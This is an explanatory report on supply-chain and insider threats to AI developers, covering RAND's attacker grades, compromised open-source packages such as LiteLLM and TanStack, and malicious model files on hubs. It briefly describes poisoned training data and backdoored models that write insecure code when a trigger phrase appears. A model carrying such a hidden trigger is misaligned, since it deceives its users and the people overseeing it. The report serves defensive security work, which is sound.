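# Supply-chain and insider routes into AI development: contractors, open-source software, clouds and hardware

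## What does an AI developer depend on, and what can an intruder gain?

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something or someone the target relies on, such as a supplier, a software package or a device. An insider is a person with authorised access, usually an employee or contractor, who misuses that access or whom someone else exploits. Both are old problems in computer security. Companies that train advanced AI models now worry about them because their work is worth stealing and depends heavily on other people's software, data, labour and hardware.

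In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Sherman (2025) argued that existing security practices, such as encryption, access controls and continuous monitoring, could already deal with many of the risks to AI data. He saw at least two risks that these practices don't cover. An attacker can add doctored examples to the training data or plant a hidden behaviour in the model itself, and encryption does little to prevent either.

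### From raw text to a running service

Developers train language models on data from many sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, reports that the training data for Claude Opus 5 included more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one; four tokens make about three words) and more than a billion images. Some of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, the sites where programmers share code and AI researchers share models and data. Anthropic also licensed material from rightsholders, obtained private datasets from unnamed third parties, and ran its own web crawler from March 2024 to July 2026. It added chats from users who had allowed it, physical texts it had acquired, and synthetic data generated by other AI models. At this step,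 the developer therefore depends on outsiders ranging from companies under contract to anyone who can edit a public web page.

A supplier can change how it cleans or formats its data without downstream systems registering a new version, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), a study from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Someone who alters one routing rule in the software that fetches and sorts the data can also change the make-up of a training set while the sources and the training code stay the same.

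AI developers also depend on people who label data, rank a model's answers or try to make it misbehave. Anthropic finds workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing through outside "data work platforms", according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and policies. Google Cloud lists the American firm Innodata as a data labeller for its AI services, working from India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Developers then train the model towards the answers that people preferred, so each labeller has a small influence on the resulting model.

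Training runs on a cluster, a large group of machines that work on one job together. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company developed Claude Opus 4.7 on computers rented from Amazon and Google, using the software frameworks PyTorch, JAX and Triton. Such frameworks run on top of chip drivers, libraries that pass results between chips, and container images, which are ready-made bundles of a program and everything it needs to run. Many teams start from an image that Nvidia publishes. Cesarano and Monperrus note that when Nvidia patches that image, the training jobs and public-facing services built on it change too. Training produces numbers called model weights, and saved copies of them are called checkpoints.

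Before release, the developer tests the model, often with open-source benchmark software and partly with the outside workers already mentioned. A configuration file sets which tests to run and what scores count as a pass. Someone who changed a threshold in that file could change which model ships without altering the model or the data.

Developers also depend on outside companies to serve their models to the public. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* included nineteen such companies as of July 9, 2026. Six of them supply cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. TaskUs, working from the Philippines, and Accenture, working from the Philippines and North America, handle customer support and review flagged content. Snowflake warehouses data and Okta authenticates users. OpenAI compiled the list to account for customer data, so it doesn't show which suppliers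 can get near the company's weights or research code. According to ConductAtlas's extract from Anthropic's own list, Anthropic serves all its products from the Google, Amazon and Microsoft clouds, all three of which also supply its rival OpenAI. Anthropic tells its customers that by default it may route their traffic to the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia.

Developers also feed logs and user ratings from the running service into later training, so an intruder who reaches only that service may still be able to influence the next model.

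### What there is to take, or to change

The most obvious gain for an intruder is private data, including licensed datasets and customers' chatbot conversations, which can be very personal. An intruder who can run their own jobs on a developer's cluster also gets free use of expensive computing power. Reported training costs for two 2023 models were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

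An intruder may also want to tamper with the AI system. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, argue that attackers are shifting from the traditional goals of gaining access and moving through a network towards manipulating an AI system's output. An attacker might slow the system down, flood its operators with false alarms or make it less accurate. Smith and Ingram add that someone who already has access to the computers will often find this easier than using the mathematical tricks for fooling AI models that fill the academic literature. Altering a model at the developer is worse than altering it at one customer, because every later user gets the altered model.

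Model weights and algorithmic insights, the remaining two targets, have been studied the most, chiefly at RAND, an American policy research organisation. The consequences of theft differ greatly between the two.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on weights because they are the product of a developer's expensive data, research and computation. For GPT-4, that computation would have taken a single chip an estimated thousands of years. Weights are stored as a file, and a thief who copies it avoids all of that work. The thief still needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure it had before training began, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The defender's main advantage is the file's size, because a frontier model (one at or beyond the best of its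 day) takes up terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than an email. But RAND counted at least one case by 2024, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. An insight may be a better architecture, a method of cleaning data at scale, a way of tuning a model after its main training or a trick for running it more cheaply. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit in a few sentences, and an insight's value seems to have little relation to how hard it is to steal. Participants in RAND's expert workshop gave the example of attention, the central mechanism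 of the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. They said an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company also can't secure its insights in one place, because they are spread across code, documents, slides, chat threads and the memories of its staff.

A thief who steals a training method can use it to improve every model they train with it afterwards. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's preferences between answers. Somebody who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made their own later models much more usable. A stolen method is of little direct use without chips, data and capable engineers, although a thief who lacks them can sell it to someone who has them.

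Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind on methods that stole everything it was missing would need about an eighth of the computing power it needed before for the same performance. This is roughly an upper bound, since no one steals everything and some methods become outdated or public within weeks.

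RAND also points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with, according to public accounts, about a tenth of the computing power and budget. RAND doesn't allege theft in this case, but uses DeepSeek to show that good methods can save computing power and money. The example is shaky evidence of how much they save. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the research and experiments before it, and analysts have put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

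Weights and insights overlap as targets, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them. The architecture falls between the two, since a weight thief also needs it and an engineer could memorize it. But weights are far larger than insights, so the dangerous routes differ. An intruder who wants weights needs a way to move terabytes out of a guarded server, while a contractor who sees the right screen may be able to take an insight.

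### RAND's five grades of attacker

Stopping an amateur hacker and stopping a foreign intelligence service require different defences, so RAND sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It set out the grades in 2024 and used them again in 2026. RAND describes each grade by the largest operation it includes.

| Grade | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
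|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; better hackers firing at random | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Many leading state-backed groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
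| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The grades apply to operations, not organisations, so even a strong hacking group's operation counts as OC2 when the group puts little effort into it. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. These round numbers came from discussions with experts, and RAND treats them as marks along a continuum.

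RAND's OC3 grade is awkward because it covers both a disgruntled senior researcher and a ten-person criminal gang. The researcher has far less money and hacking skill, but RAND groups the two because a company must spend about as much to stop either one. The scale fits less well when a state plants an agent on the staff, because that person has both an employee's access and an intelligence service's backing.

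RAND matches the attackers with five security levels, SL1 to SL5 (ISL1 to ISL5 in the version for insights). A system at a given level could probably stop most attacks of the same-numbered grade, though for level five RAND claims only that this is plausible. Both studies concern theft and leave tampering with a model largely out of scope, so RAND gives no assurance that a developer that meets a given level is equally safe from sabotage.

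### Four supply-chain routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a developer's insights, grouped into nine categories. Bribing employees and planting hires fall under human intelligence. Supply-chain attacks are a separate category with four routes.

One route into an AI developer is through the services and equipment it uses, including computers, AI chips, operating systems, code repositories, chat software and the build pipeline (the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes software). An attacker can corrupt a product at the factory, intercept it during shipping, or own the manufacturer. The CIA and German intelligence, for example, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to other governments.

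Vendors with access to a developer's information are a separate route, because an intruder who breaks into the vendor can steal the developer's secrets even if the vendor's product works perfectly. For an AI company, these vendors include cloud providers, collaboration tools such as Slack and Notion, security products that can read the codebase, and consultants. The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the government's staff records, began with credentials (passwords or other proof of the right to log in) stolen from a subcontractor. A single company can provide both routes, as GitHub does, because developers build with it and also store their code there.

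In a front operation, an intelligence service sets up a company that offers consulting, supplies or investment, or invents an academic who proposes a collaboration, and then collects what it learns over months or years. Long operations of this kind fall under OC4 and OC5, though a sham conference invitation costs far less. RAND's 2024 study had no separate entry for fronts. The 2026 study adds one, but its AI examples are scenarios, not documented cases.

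The last route is code and infrastructure that the developer brings into its own codebase, especially open-source packages. Attackers have used this route against XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and against PyTorch.

### How much outside software there is

Nobody outside the large developers knows exactly what software they run. Cesarano and Monperrus tried to estimate the scale by assembling a plausible stand-in. They listed the jobs that software does in building and running an AI system, such as scheduling training runs or storing finished models, and had a language model propose open-source projects for each, with references. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an engineering blog or a system paper, confirmed that somebody uses it in production. The final list has 48 projects, with at least one for every job, and each is fixed at a particular release.

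A dependency is a software package that another program needs, and it can have dependencies of its own. The 48 projects declare 4,664 dependencies. When Cesarano and Monperrus used package managers to trace every chain of dependencies to its end, the total came to 11,508 packages. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many.

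Most of the chosen code is not specific to AI. About 51 million of the 82.6 million lines belong to shared infrastructure software that packages programs, schedules them across machines, deploys them and collects their logs. This layer also accounts for most of the inherited packages. An attacker who compromises one piece of it can reach data collection, training and serving together, without knowing anything about machine learning.

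The count is too high in some ways and too low in others. It is too high because a developer may not run all 48 projects, large developers write much of their own software, and a lot of inherited code never runs. Lines of code are also a poor measure of danger, since one package with access to credentials can matter more than a million lines without it. The count is too low because Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow the indirect dependencies of the parts in C and C++, the languages used for much of the fast low-level code that AI relies on. They also left out generated code and code copied from elsewhere, and their dependency map has no links for things a program needs only while running, such as GPU drivers. The stack consists entirely of open-source projects, so it also excludes proprietary software, datasets, labelling firms, rented buildings and chips.

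## How does a tampered open-source package reach an AI developer?

To use one of those thousands of packages, an attacker must be able to publish a new version of one the AI developer already installs. The developer's own machines will then download it, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the developer first.

Programmers get open-source packages from registries, public stores such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package's maintainers, often a few volunteers or a small company, upload each version with a password or token. The registry checks that credential, but it doesn't normally check that the uploaded file matches the source code on the project's public GitHub page. Anyone who steals the credential can therefore publish different code under a name that people trust. Many projects upload through their build pipeline, so an attacker who controls the pipeline can publish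 too.

The attacker needs to do nothing more for the package to be installed. A program lists its dependencies, and each entry may name an exact version or accept any recent one. In the second case, the installer usually takes the newest version, which may be minutes old. A build pipeline can repeat this many times a day on freshly started machines with nobody watching. Transitive dependencies (the dependencies of dependencies) are installed the same way, so a company can install a poisoned package that none of its engineers has heard of.

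Once installed, the package runs with the permissions of the person or pipeline that installed it. In all the cases below, the malware used those permissions mainly to look for credentials. A programmer's laptop usually holds keys to code repositories and cloud accounts, and a build machine often holds the keys for publishing software. If one of those keys belongs to the maintainer of another package, the attacker can tamper with that package and collect credentials from everyone who installs it.

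### A name collision at PyTorch, December 2022

An attacker can sometimes skip the initial theft, as one did in December 2022 with the AI framework PyTorch. PyTorch's nightly test builds needed a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept on its own server. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so the attacker uploaded a malicious package there under the same name. Python's standard installer checked both places and gave PyPI priority. Anyone who used it to install the nightly build on Linux between December 25 and December 30 got the malicious package.

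Security researchers call this dependency confusion. The attacker only had to know the name of a package that PyTorch fetched from outside the public registry, and never touched PyTorch's code, accounts or servers.

The fake torchtriton collected the machine's name, its environment variables (settings that often include passwords), the user's SSH keys (files that let a programmer log in to other machines) and up to a thousand files from the home folder. A message on the receiving server described the operation as research into who was vulnerable, but that research would not have required taking SSH keys. Press reports at the time put downloads of the fake package at a little over 2,300. Users of the stable PyTorch release were safe. The PyTorch team renamed its package and put a placeholder on PyPI.

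### From a security scanner to LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets a program send requests to more than 100 language models in one common format. The cloud security company Wiz found it in 36% of the cloud environments in its data (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026). A gateway needs a key for every AI service it passes requests to, so many keys end up stored in one place, as Williams pointed out in *AI Autopsy* (2026). A company that trains its own models has less use for a gateway than its customers do, but it may still install LiteLLM as part of another tool.

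The attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that developers use to check their software for known security holes. A criminal group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy on March 19, 2026, according to HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack*. LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as one of its security checks.

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explained what they thought had happened next in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), a written version of a public meeting. The pipeline used whatever version of the Trivy security scanner was current, so it ran the compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read settings that only the publishing step needed, including long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the stores for LiteLLM's Docker container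 images.

The attackers could then bypass the pipeline and upload straight to PyPI. They uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.7, on March 24 at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 13 minutes later. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source repository, so reading the code on GitHub before installing would not have revealed the attack.

In LiteLLM version 1.82.7, the malicious code sat inside the gateway component and ran only when a program loaded that component. Version 1.82.8 also had a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough to expose a developer, as Willison explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026). The malware gathered SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, and tokens for Kubernetes, which many companies use to schedule programs across a cluster. It also tried to spread through those clusters and install a backdoor that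 could fetch further programs, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*.

A bug exposed the attack. The startup file in 1.82.8 launched so many copies of itself that it crashed the computer of a researcher at FutureSearch, an AI company. The researcher was using the code editor Cursor at the time, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). Callum McMahon of FutureSearch traced the cause and raised the alarm. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recorded at 13:03 UTC that hundreds of bots had flooded the GitHub thread where users were discussing the problem, and that somebody with control of the owner's account had closed it as "not planned". Without the bug, the packages could well have stayed up much longer.

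Sources disagree about how long the tampered files stayed up. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39, until PyPI quarantined the project. HackerNoon's timeline puts the quarantine at about 11:25. But *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), from the security company Integrity360, says FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48 and PyPI quarantined the project at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. If FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI and only found it at 11:48, PyPI had no reason to act half an hour earlier. LiteLLM told users to check any installation made before 16:00, by which time its staff and PyPI had deleted the files. That later cut-off is the safer one for anyone deciding whether to replace their passwords.

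LiteLLM's official Docker image wasn't affected, because it specified exact versions of its dependencies. But some frameworks for building AI agents installed LiteLLM automatically, so people could be affected without having chosen it. One later victim was Mercor, which supplies human-made training data to AI developers.

TeamPCP may not have been targeting AI companies. Trend Micro, a security company that traced the campaign from Trivy to LiteLLM, says it did not specifically target AI infrastructure. Kiran Raj, a researcher at Endor Labs quoted by ITPro, saw a deliberate pattern of choosing tools that run close to valuable credentials. The group had also attacked tools from Checkmarx, another security company. LiteLLM, an AI gateway, fits that pattern whether or not the attackers cared about AI.

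### Counting the March victims

In August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack. It linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). CloudSEK, another security company, gave figures of close to 2,500 exposed organisations and 430,000 build pipelines.

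These are estimates of exposure that analysts reconstructed after the fact. Settings stolen from a build machine often include the name of a company, repository or internal server, which analysts can use to work out where the malware probably ran. But a company's domain may appear in the stolen data because a supplier or former employee had it in a configuration file. The credentials found with it may have expired, or the company may have replaced them the same afternoon. Confirming that a company was a victim would require evidence that an attacker used the credentials to get in, or an admission from the company.

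The pipeline figure is even harder to interpret, because a single company can run thousands of pipelines. The near match between 2,488 and 2,500 adds little confidence if the two companies were counting the same stolen data. The figures could also be too low, because they would leave out any organisation whose stolen files didn't identify it. They are useful as a list of companies that should have changed their passwords, and they put the number of organisations with something to check in the thousands.

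### TanStack and OpenAI, May 2026

After March, Dholakia and Jaff planned to replace LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones that the pipeline creates for each release. This is sensible because a thief can't save a temporary credential and use it a month later. Less than two months later, an attack on another project got around that protection.

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions across 42 of its npm packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack said nobody had tricked a maintainer or stolen a password.

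The attacker combined three known kinds of weakness, which GitLab described in its advisory database. On GitHub, a stranger can propose a change to a public project, and the project's automated systems often test the proposal before anyone reads it. TanStack's systems gave such a proposal too much trust, which let the attacker place files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release pipeline also used. When the pipeline next ran, it loaded the planted files, and they copied its temporary publishing token from the computer's memory. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) quotes TanStack as saying "our own CI pipeline stole its own publish token for them". The token was short-lived, but that didn't protect it because the attacker's code was already there when the pipeline created it.

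An outside researcher noticed the tampered versions within 20 to 26 minutes, and the maintainers marked them as unsafe within the hour, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The npm registry removed the files later that evening.

By then the malware had run on two OpenAI employees' devices. Two days after the attack, OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had got into some of the internal source code repositories the two employees could use. The company said that only "limited credential material" had left those repositories, and that it had found no evidence of harm to customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

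The affected repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Operating systems check these signatures to confirm who made a program, so someone with a stolen certificate might be able to pass off a malicious app as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had tried, but it replaced its certificates anyway, and everyone using its Mac apps had to update by June 12. OpenAI had already changed its Mac certificates in April, after a tampered copy of Axios, another JavaScript library, reached its signing pipeline.

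The Axios incident had also prompted OpenAI to introduce settings that block packages until they reach a minimum age. OpenAI was still rolling out the settings when it lost credentials about six weeks later. The two employees' devices didn't have them yet, and OpenAI said they would have prevented the download.

OpenAI's assurances deserve some weight because it had hired an outside forensics company, admitted the gap in its own defences, and disclosed the problem with the certificates. But it published these assurances on May 13, so its finding that nobody had misused the stolen credentials covered two days at most. Other victims of the same attack found intruders in their repositories only after that date.

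Mistral AI, a French company that trains its own language models, said the attack that affected OpenAI had also involved one of its own developers' devices. TeamPCP threatened to leak about five gigabytes of what it said was Mistral's internal source code and asked $25,000 for it. Five gigabytes is far too small for a frontier model's weights, but it could hold a lot of code, including algorithmic insights. The size and description of the archive come from TeamPCP, which was trying to sell it.

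### LiteLLM again, October 2026

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. It moved releases to a private repository, signed its Docker images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to approve publication, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* (2026), a German trade report. In October an attacker bypassed all these controls with a key LiteLLM had accidentally leaked.

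LiteLLM's engineers run AI agents through an internal tool called the Agent Platform. On May 27, 2026, someone at the company published a configuration file on GitHub that contained the tool's master key. According to LiteLLM's root-cause analysis, quoted in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), staff quickly spotted the mistake, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

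It still worked 136 days later, on October 10, when an unknown attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform. The platform held a GitHub token so that the agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. A token with narrow rights would have been enough for that, but LiteLLM had given the platform an unrestricted token belonging to an owner of its whole GitHub organisation, so the attacker gained control of every repository. The attacker then ran LiteLLM's own automation to obtain the tokens of two more engineers, and deleted the records of those runs within minutes.

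Nothing visible happened for the next eleven days. Early in the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule so that it could release bug fixes more often. The new rule let any two engineers start and approve a release without the office laptop. On October 21 the attacker, who held the tokens of three engineers, switched off the protections on the release code. They then pointed the pipeline at a copy of the project in a GitHub account called Berri-AI, which differs from the real BerriAI only by the hyphen. They started the release with one engineer's token, approved it with another's and used the third to delete the records.

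LiteLLM's pipeline then built and signed the malicious version, 1.107.0, as it would any other. The signature correctly showed that the package came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but it couldn't show that someone had changed where the pipeline got its code.

The new malware also ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. It searched for cloud and SSH keys, saved browser logins, the login files of AI coding tools including Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and the AI providers' keys in the gateway's database. Users of the standard Docker image had been safe in March, but this time several tags, including the one for the latest version, served the malicious build.

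The day after the attack, Help Net Security reported that LiteLLM thought the GitHub tokens had leaked into the logs of an internal LiteLLM server, which the attacker had probably entered through a software flaw. The root-cause analysis, published on October 23, traced the attack to the master key instead. First accounts of a breach often change, which is another reason to treat OpenAI's two-day-old findings in May as provisional.

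Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 104 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Wiz reported about 49,000 downloads, as Martin wrote in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). That is about 470 downloads a minute.

The number of people affected is much less certain. Martin mentions tens of thousands of users, but one build pipeline can download a package many times in an hour, and security companies automatically download new packages to inspect them. On the other hand, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the count of 49,000 downloads came from ClickPy, a service that tracks PyPI downloads, so it leaves out the Docker images.

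The security company Socket puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or around 2,300 a minute. The malicious version was therefore downloaded at about a fifth of the whole package's usual rate. The comparison is rough because traffic varies over the day, but it suggests that most automated installations during the attack requested and received an older version.

About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz said this matched the habits of criminals who run AI services at their victims' expense. By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the October release.

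### After the package is gone

| Attack | Malicious release available for | First outside alarm | First known use of stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | About 5 days | About 5 days | Unknown |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes to 3 hours (accounts differ) | About 70 minutes, on Integrity360's timeline | Within 24 hours in some cases |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Until the same evening | 20 to 26 minutes | About 2.5 days, at one victim |
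| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 104 minutes on PyPI, 154 minutes as a Docker image | 27 minutes | Within about 4.5 hours |

Detection was much faster in 2026 than in 2022, mostly because outside researchers and security companies now watch the registries closely. But removing a package doesn't undo the theft of data it has already collected. The 27 minutes for the October attack are also counted from publication, when the attacker had already controlled LiteLLM's repositories for eleven days without anyone raising an alarm.

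The victim in the table's TanStack row is Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) shows that a single stolen credential can be enough for an attacker. The malware ran on Grafana's build machines on the evening of May 11. Security staff noticed and replaced what they believed were all the stolen credentials, but they missed one. On May 14 an intruder used it to start copying all the company's repositories, and a ransom demand followed the next day. Grafana refused to pay. It found no sign that the intruder had altered its released code or reached customers' systems, and the investigators it hired from Google's Mandiant agreed about the code. Reaching that conclusion took several weeks, thousands of code reviews and a freeze on non-critical changes.

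CrowdSec, a French security company, took much longer to find out. A departing employee had kept his GitHub access to finish some work, and CrowdSec believes the TanStack malware took a token from his laptop. On May 22 someone used his account to copy about 170 private repositories, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). CrowdSec removed the account three days later as a matter of routine. It learned of the theft only months later, and the code appeared on a forum in September. The token left no trace in the GitHub logs that CrowdSec could check. An AI company in the same position could have research code stolen and no reason to suspect it until somebody offered the code for sale.

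GitHub was breached indirectly, after one of its employees installed a malicious version of Nx Console, a popular code editor add-on. The attackers went on to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's private repositories. Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* traces this breach to TanStack as well. GitHub's employee could be exposed through someone else's compromise without installing a TanStack package, just as LiteLLM's users were exposed in March through a scanner that LiteLLM had chosen.

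Ordinary criminals can now attempt this kind of attack. After the TanStack attack, TeamPCP released its self-spreading malware for free and announced a contest with a criminal forum, offering $1,000 in cryptocurrency to people who used it to compromise open-source packages. RAND's lowest grade of attacker, OC1, has a budget of at most $1,000 for an entire operation. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of the group, but anyone who downloaded the malware still has it.

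## Can a downloaded model or dataset carry an attack?

A downloaded model or dataset can carry an attack in two ways. It can contain malicious code that runs when somebody opens it, as a tampered package does when somebody installs it. A model can also learn a hidden behaviour during training, such as writing insecure software whenever a particular phrase comes up. The file may then contain only numbers, with no malicious code for a virus scanner to detect.

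AI developers face both dangers because they download from the same public sites as everyone else. Hugging Face alone hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026.

### Model files that run code

The danger in a downloaded model comes from the way programmers save its weights, which can't do anything by themselves. Many use pickle, a format built into the Python language that can store almost any object from a running program. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python follows them when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction to run some other command, which will run before anyone uses the model. As with a tampered package, the command has the permissions of whoever loaded the file, so it can look for the same keys and tokens.

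Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024, researchers reported roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that would run malicious code on any machine that loaded them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a three-month monitoring effort that found 91 malicious models and several malicious dataset scripts on the site, so datasets can carry this kind of attack too.

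Programmers can avoid most of the danger by saving only the numbers, as the safetensors format does. PyTorch offers a "weights only" mode, which still reads pickle files but rebuilds only arrays of numbers and a few simple values. The user also needs code for the model's architecture, which specifies how to combine the numbers, and downloading that code from the same stranger carries the same risk. ONNX, another format, describes the architecture with a limited list of mathematical operations. This greatly limits what an attacker can do, but the format is better suited to running a finished model than to training one.

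Keras, a framework closely tied to Google's TensorFlow, and Skops, a library from Hugging Face, are popular tools that promised both convenience and safety. They save the whole model and describe its structure in JSON, a plain text format that can't run by itself. Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of both tools and found that they turn the text back into working code when they load it. If the tool doesn't check carefully which functions the text names, an attacker can name a dangerous one.

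Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws, three in each tool, and all of them let a malicious model run code. One flaw made Keras silently ignore its "safe mode" when the model was in an older file format. The developers have fixed all six, but many people don't update. Keras releases from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer, safer ones. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary, because "models are code".

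#### What the scanners caught

Hugging Face scans every upload with several tools and displays the most severe verdict. With the site's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a working example of each of their six attacks, several weeks after the flaws had become public. Hugging Face labelled three "Unsafe". It labelled two "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the Skops format, and they reported no problem instead of marking the files as unchecked. The sixth got no final label because one scanner never finished scanning it. Hugging Face also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" when they contained a type of component that attackers sometimes misuse.

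Six examples are too few to estimate how often the scanners fail, and scanners improve. By April 2025 Protect AI, one of the companies that scan for Hugging Face, had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That is hundreds of times as many models as researchers had described as malicious in 2024. Because scanners raise false alarms, many of the flagged files may be harmless.

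Reassuring labels change how people feel, and perhaps how they behave. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them that the study was about security. Participants rated their comfort with a line of Keras code at 4.5 out of 10 on average when safe mode was off, and 7.8 when it was on. The number who worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8, and half of those eight were cybersecurity specialists. The sample was small and came partly through social media, but the shift was large. Most of the 53 also said that a hub with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable.

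### Models that come with their author's code

Some models won't load unless the user runs code written by the model's author. A researcher who invents a new kind of component has to publish Python code for it along with the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The user switches on an option called `trust_remote_code`, and the loading software downloads Python files from the model's page and runs them. Saving the weights in a safer format doesn't help, because the code is in a separate file.

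An attacker could copy a popular model, add malicious code and publish the result as an improved version. Publishing it from a stolen account would be more effective, because people trust a publisher they know. Siddiq and colleagues measured how many models on five hubs come with such code, and compared how the hubs were handling it as of October 2025.

| Hub | Model repositories | Share with custom code | Checks on uploads |
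|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 1.74% | Automatic scans |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 3.20% | No documented malware scan |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 4.65% | No documented malware scan |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | No scan; asks users to confirm their trust |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | Maintainers review contributions |

The percentages for the large hubs are low, but they represent about 45,000 repositories. None of the five hubs fully isolates the code from the rest of the user's machine. Hugging Face gives some organisations a "verified" badge, which confirms their identity but doesn't mean anyone has examined their models.

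Siddiq and colleagues then collected 128,487 Python files and found that 67,009 of them could run while a model was loading. They checked those files with three programs that look for weak code and one that looks for known malware. The totals overstate the danger. One program flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there concerned a debugging statement that is usually harmless. The malware detector matched something in about 7% of these repositories, but more than four-fifths of its matches were for a 3D graphics file format. Another program found more serious weaknesses in 4.6% of the repositories, mainly unsafe ways of loading files and of turning text into code.

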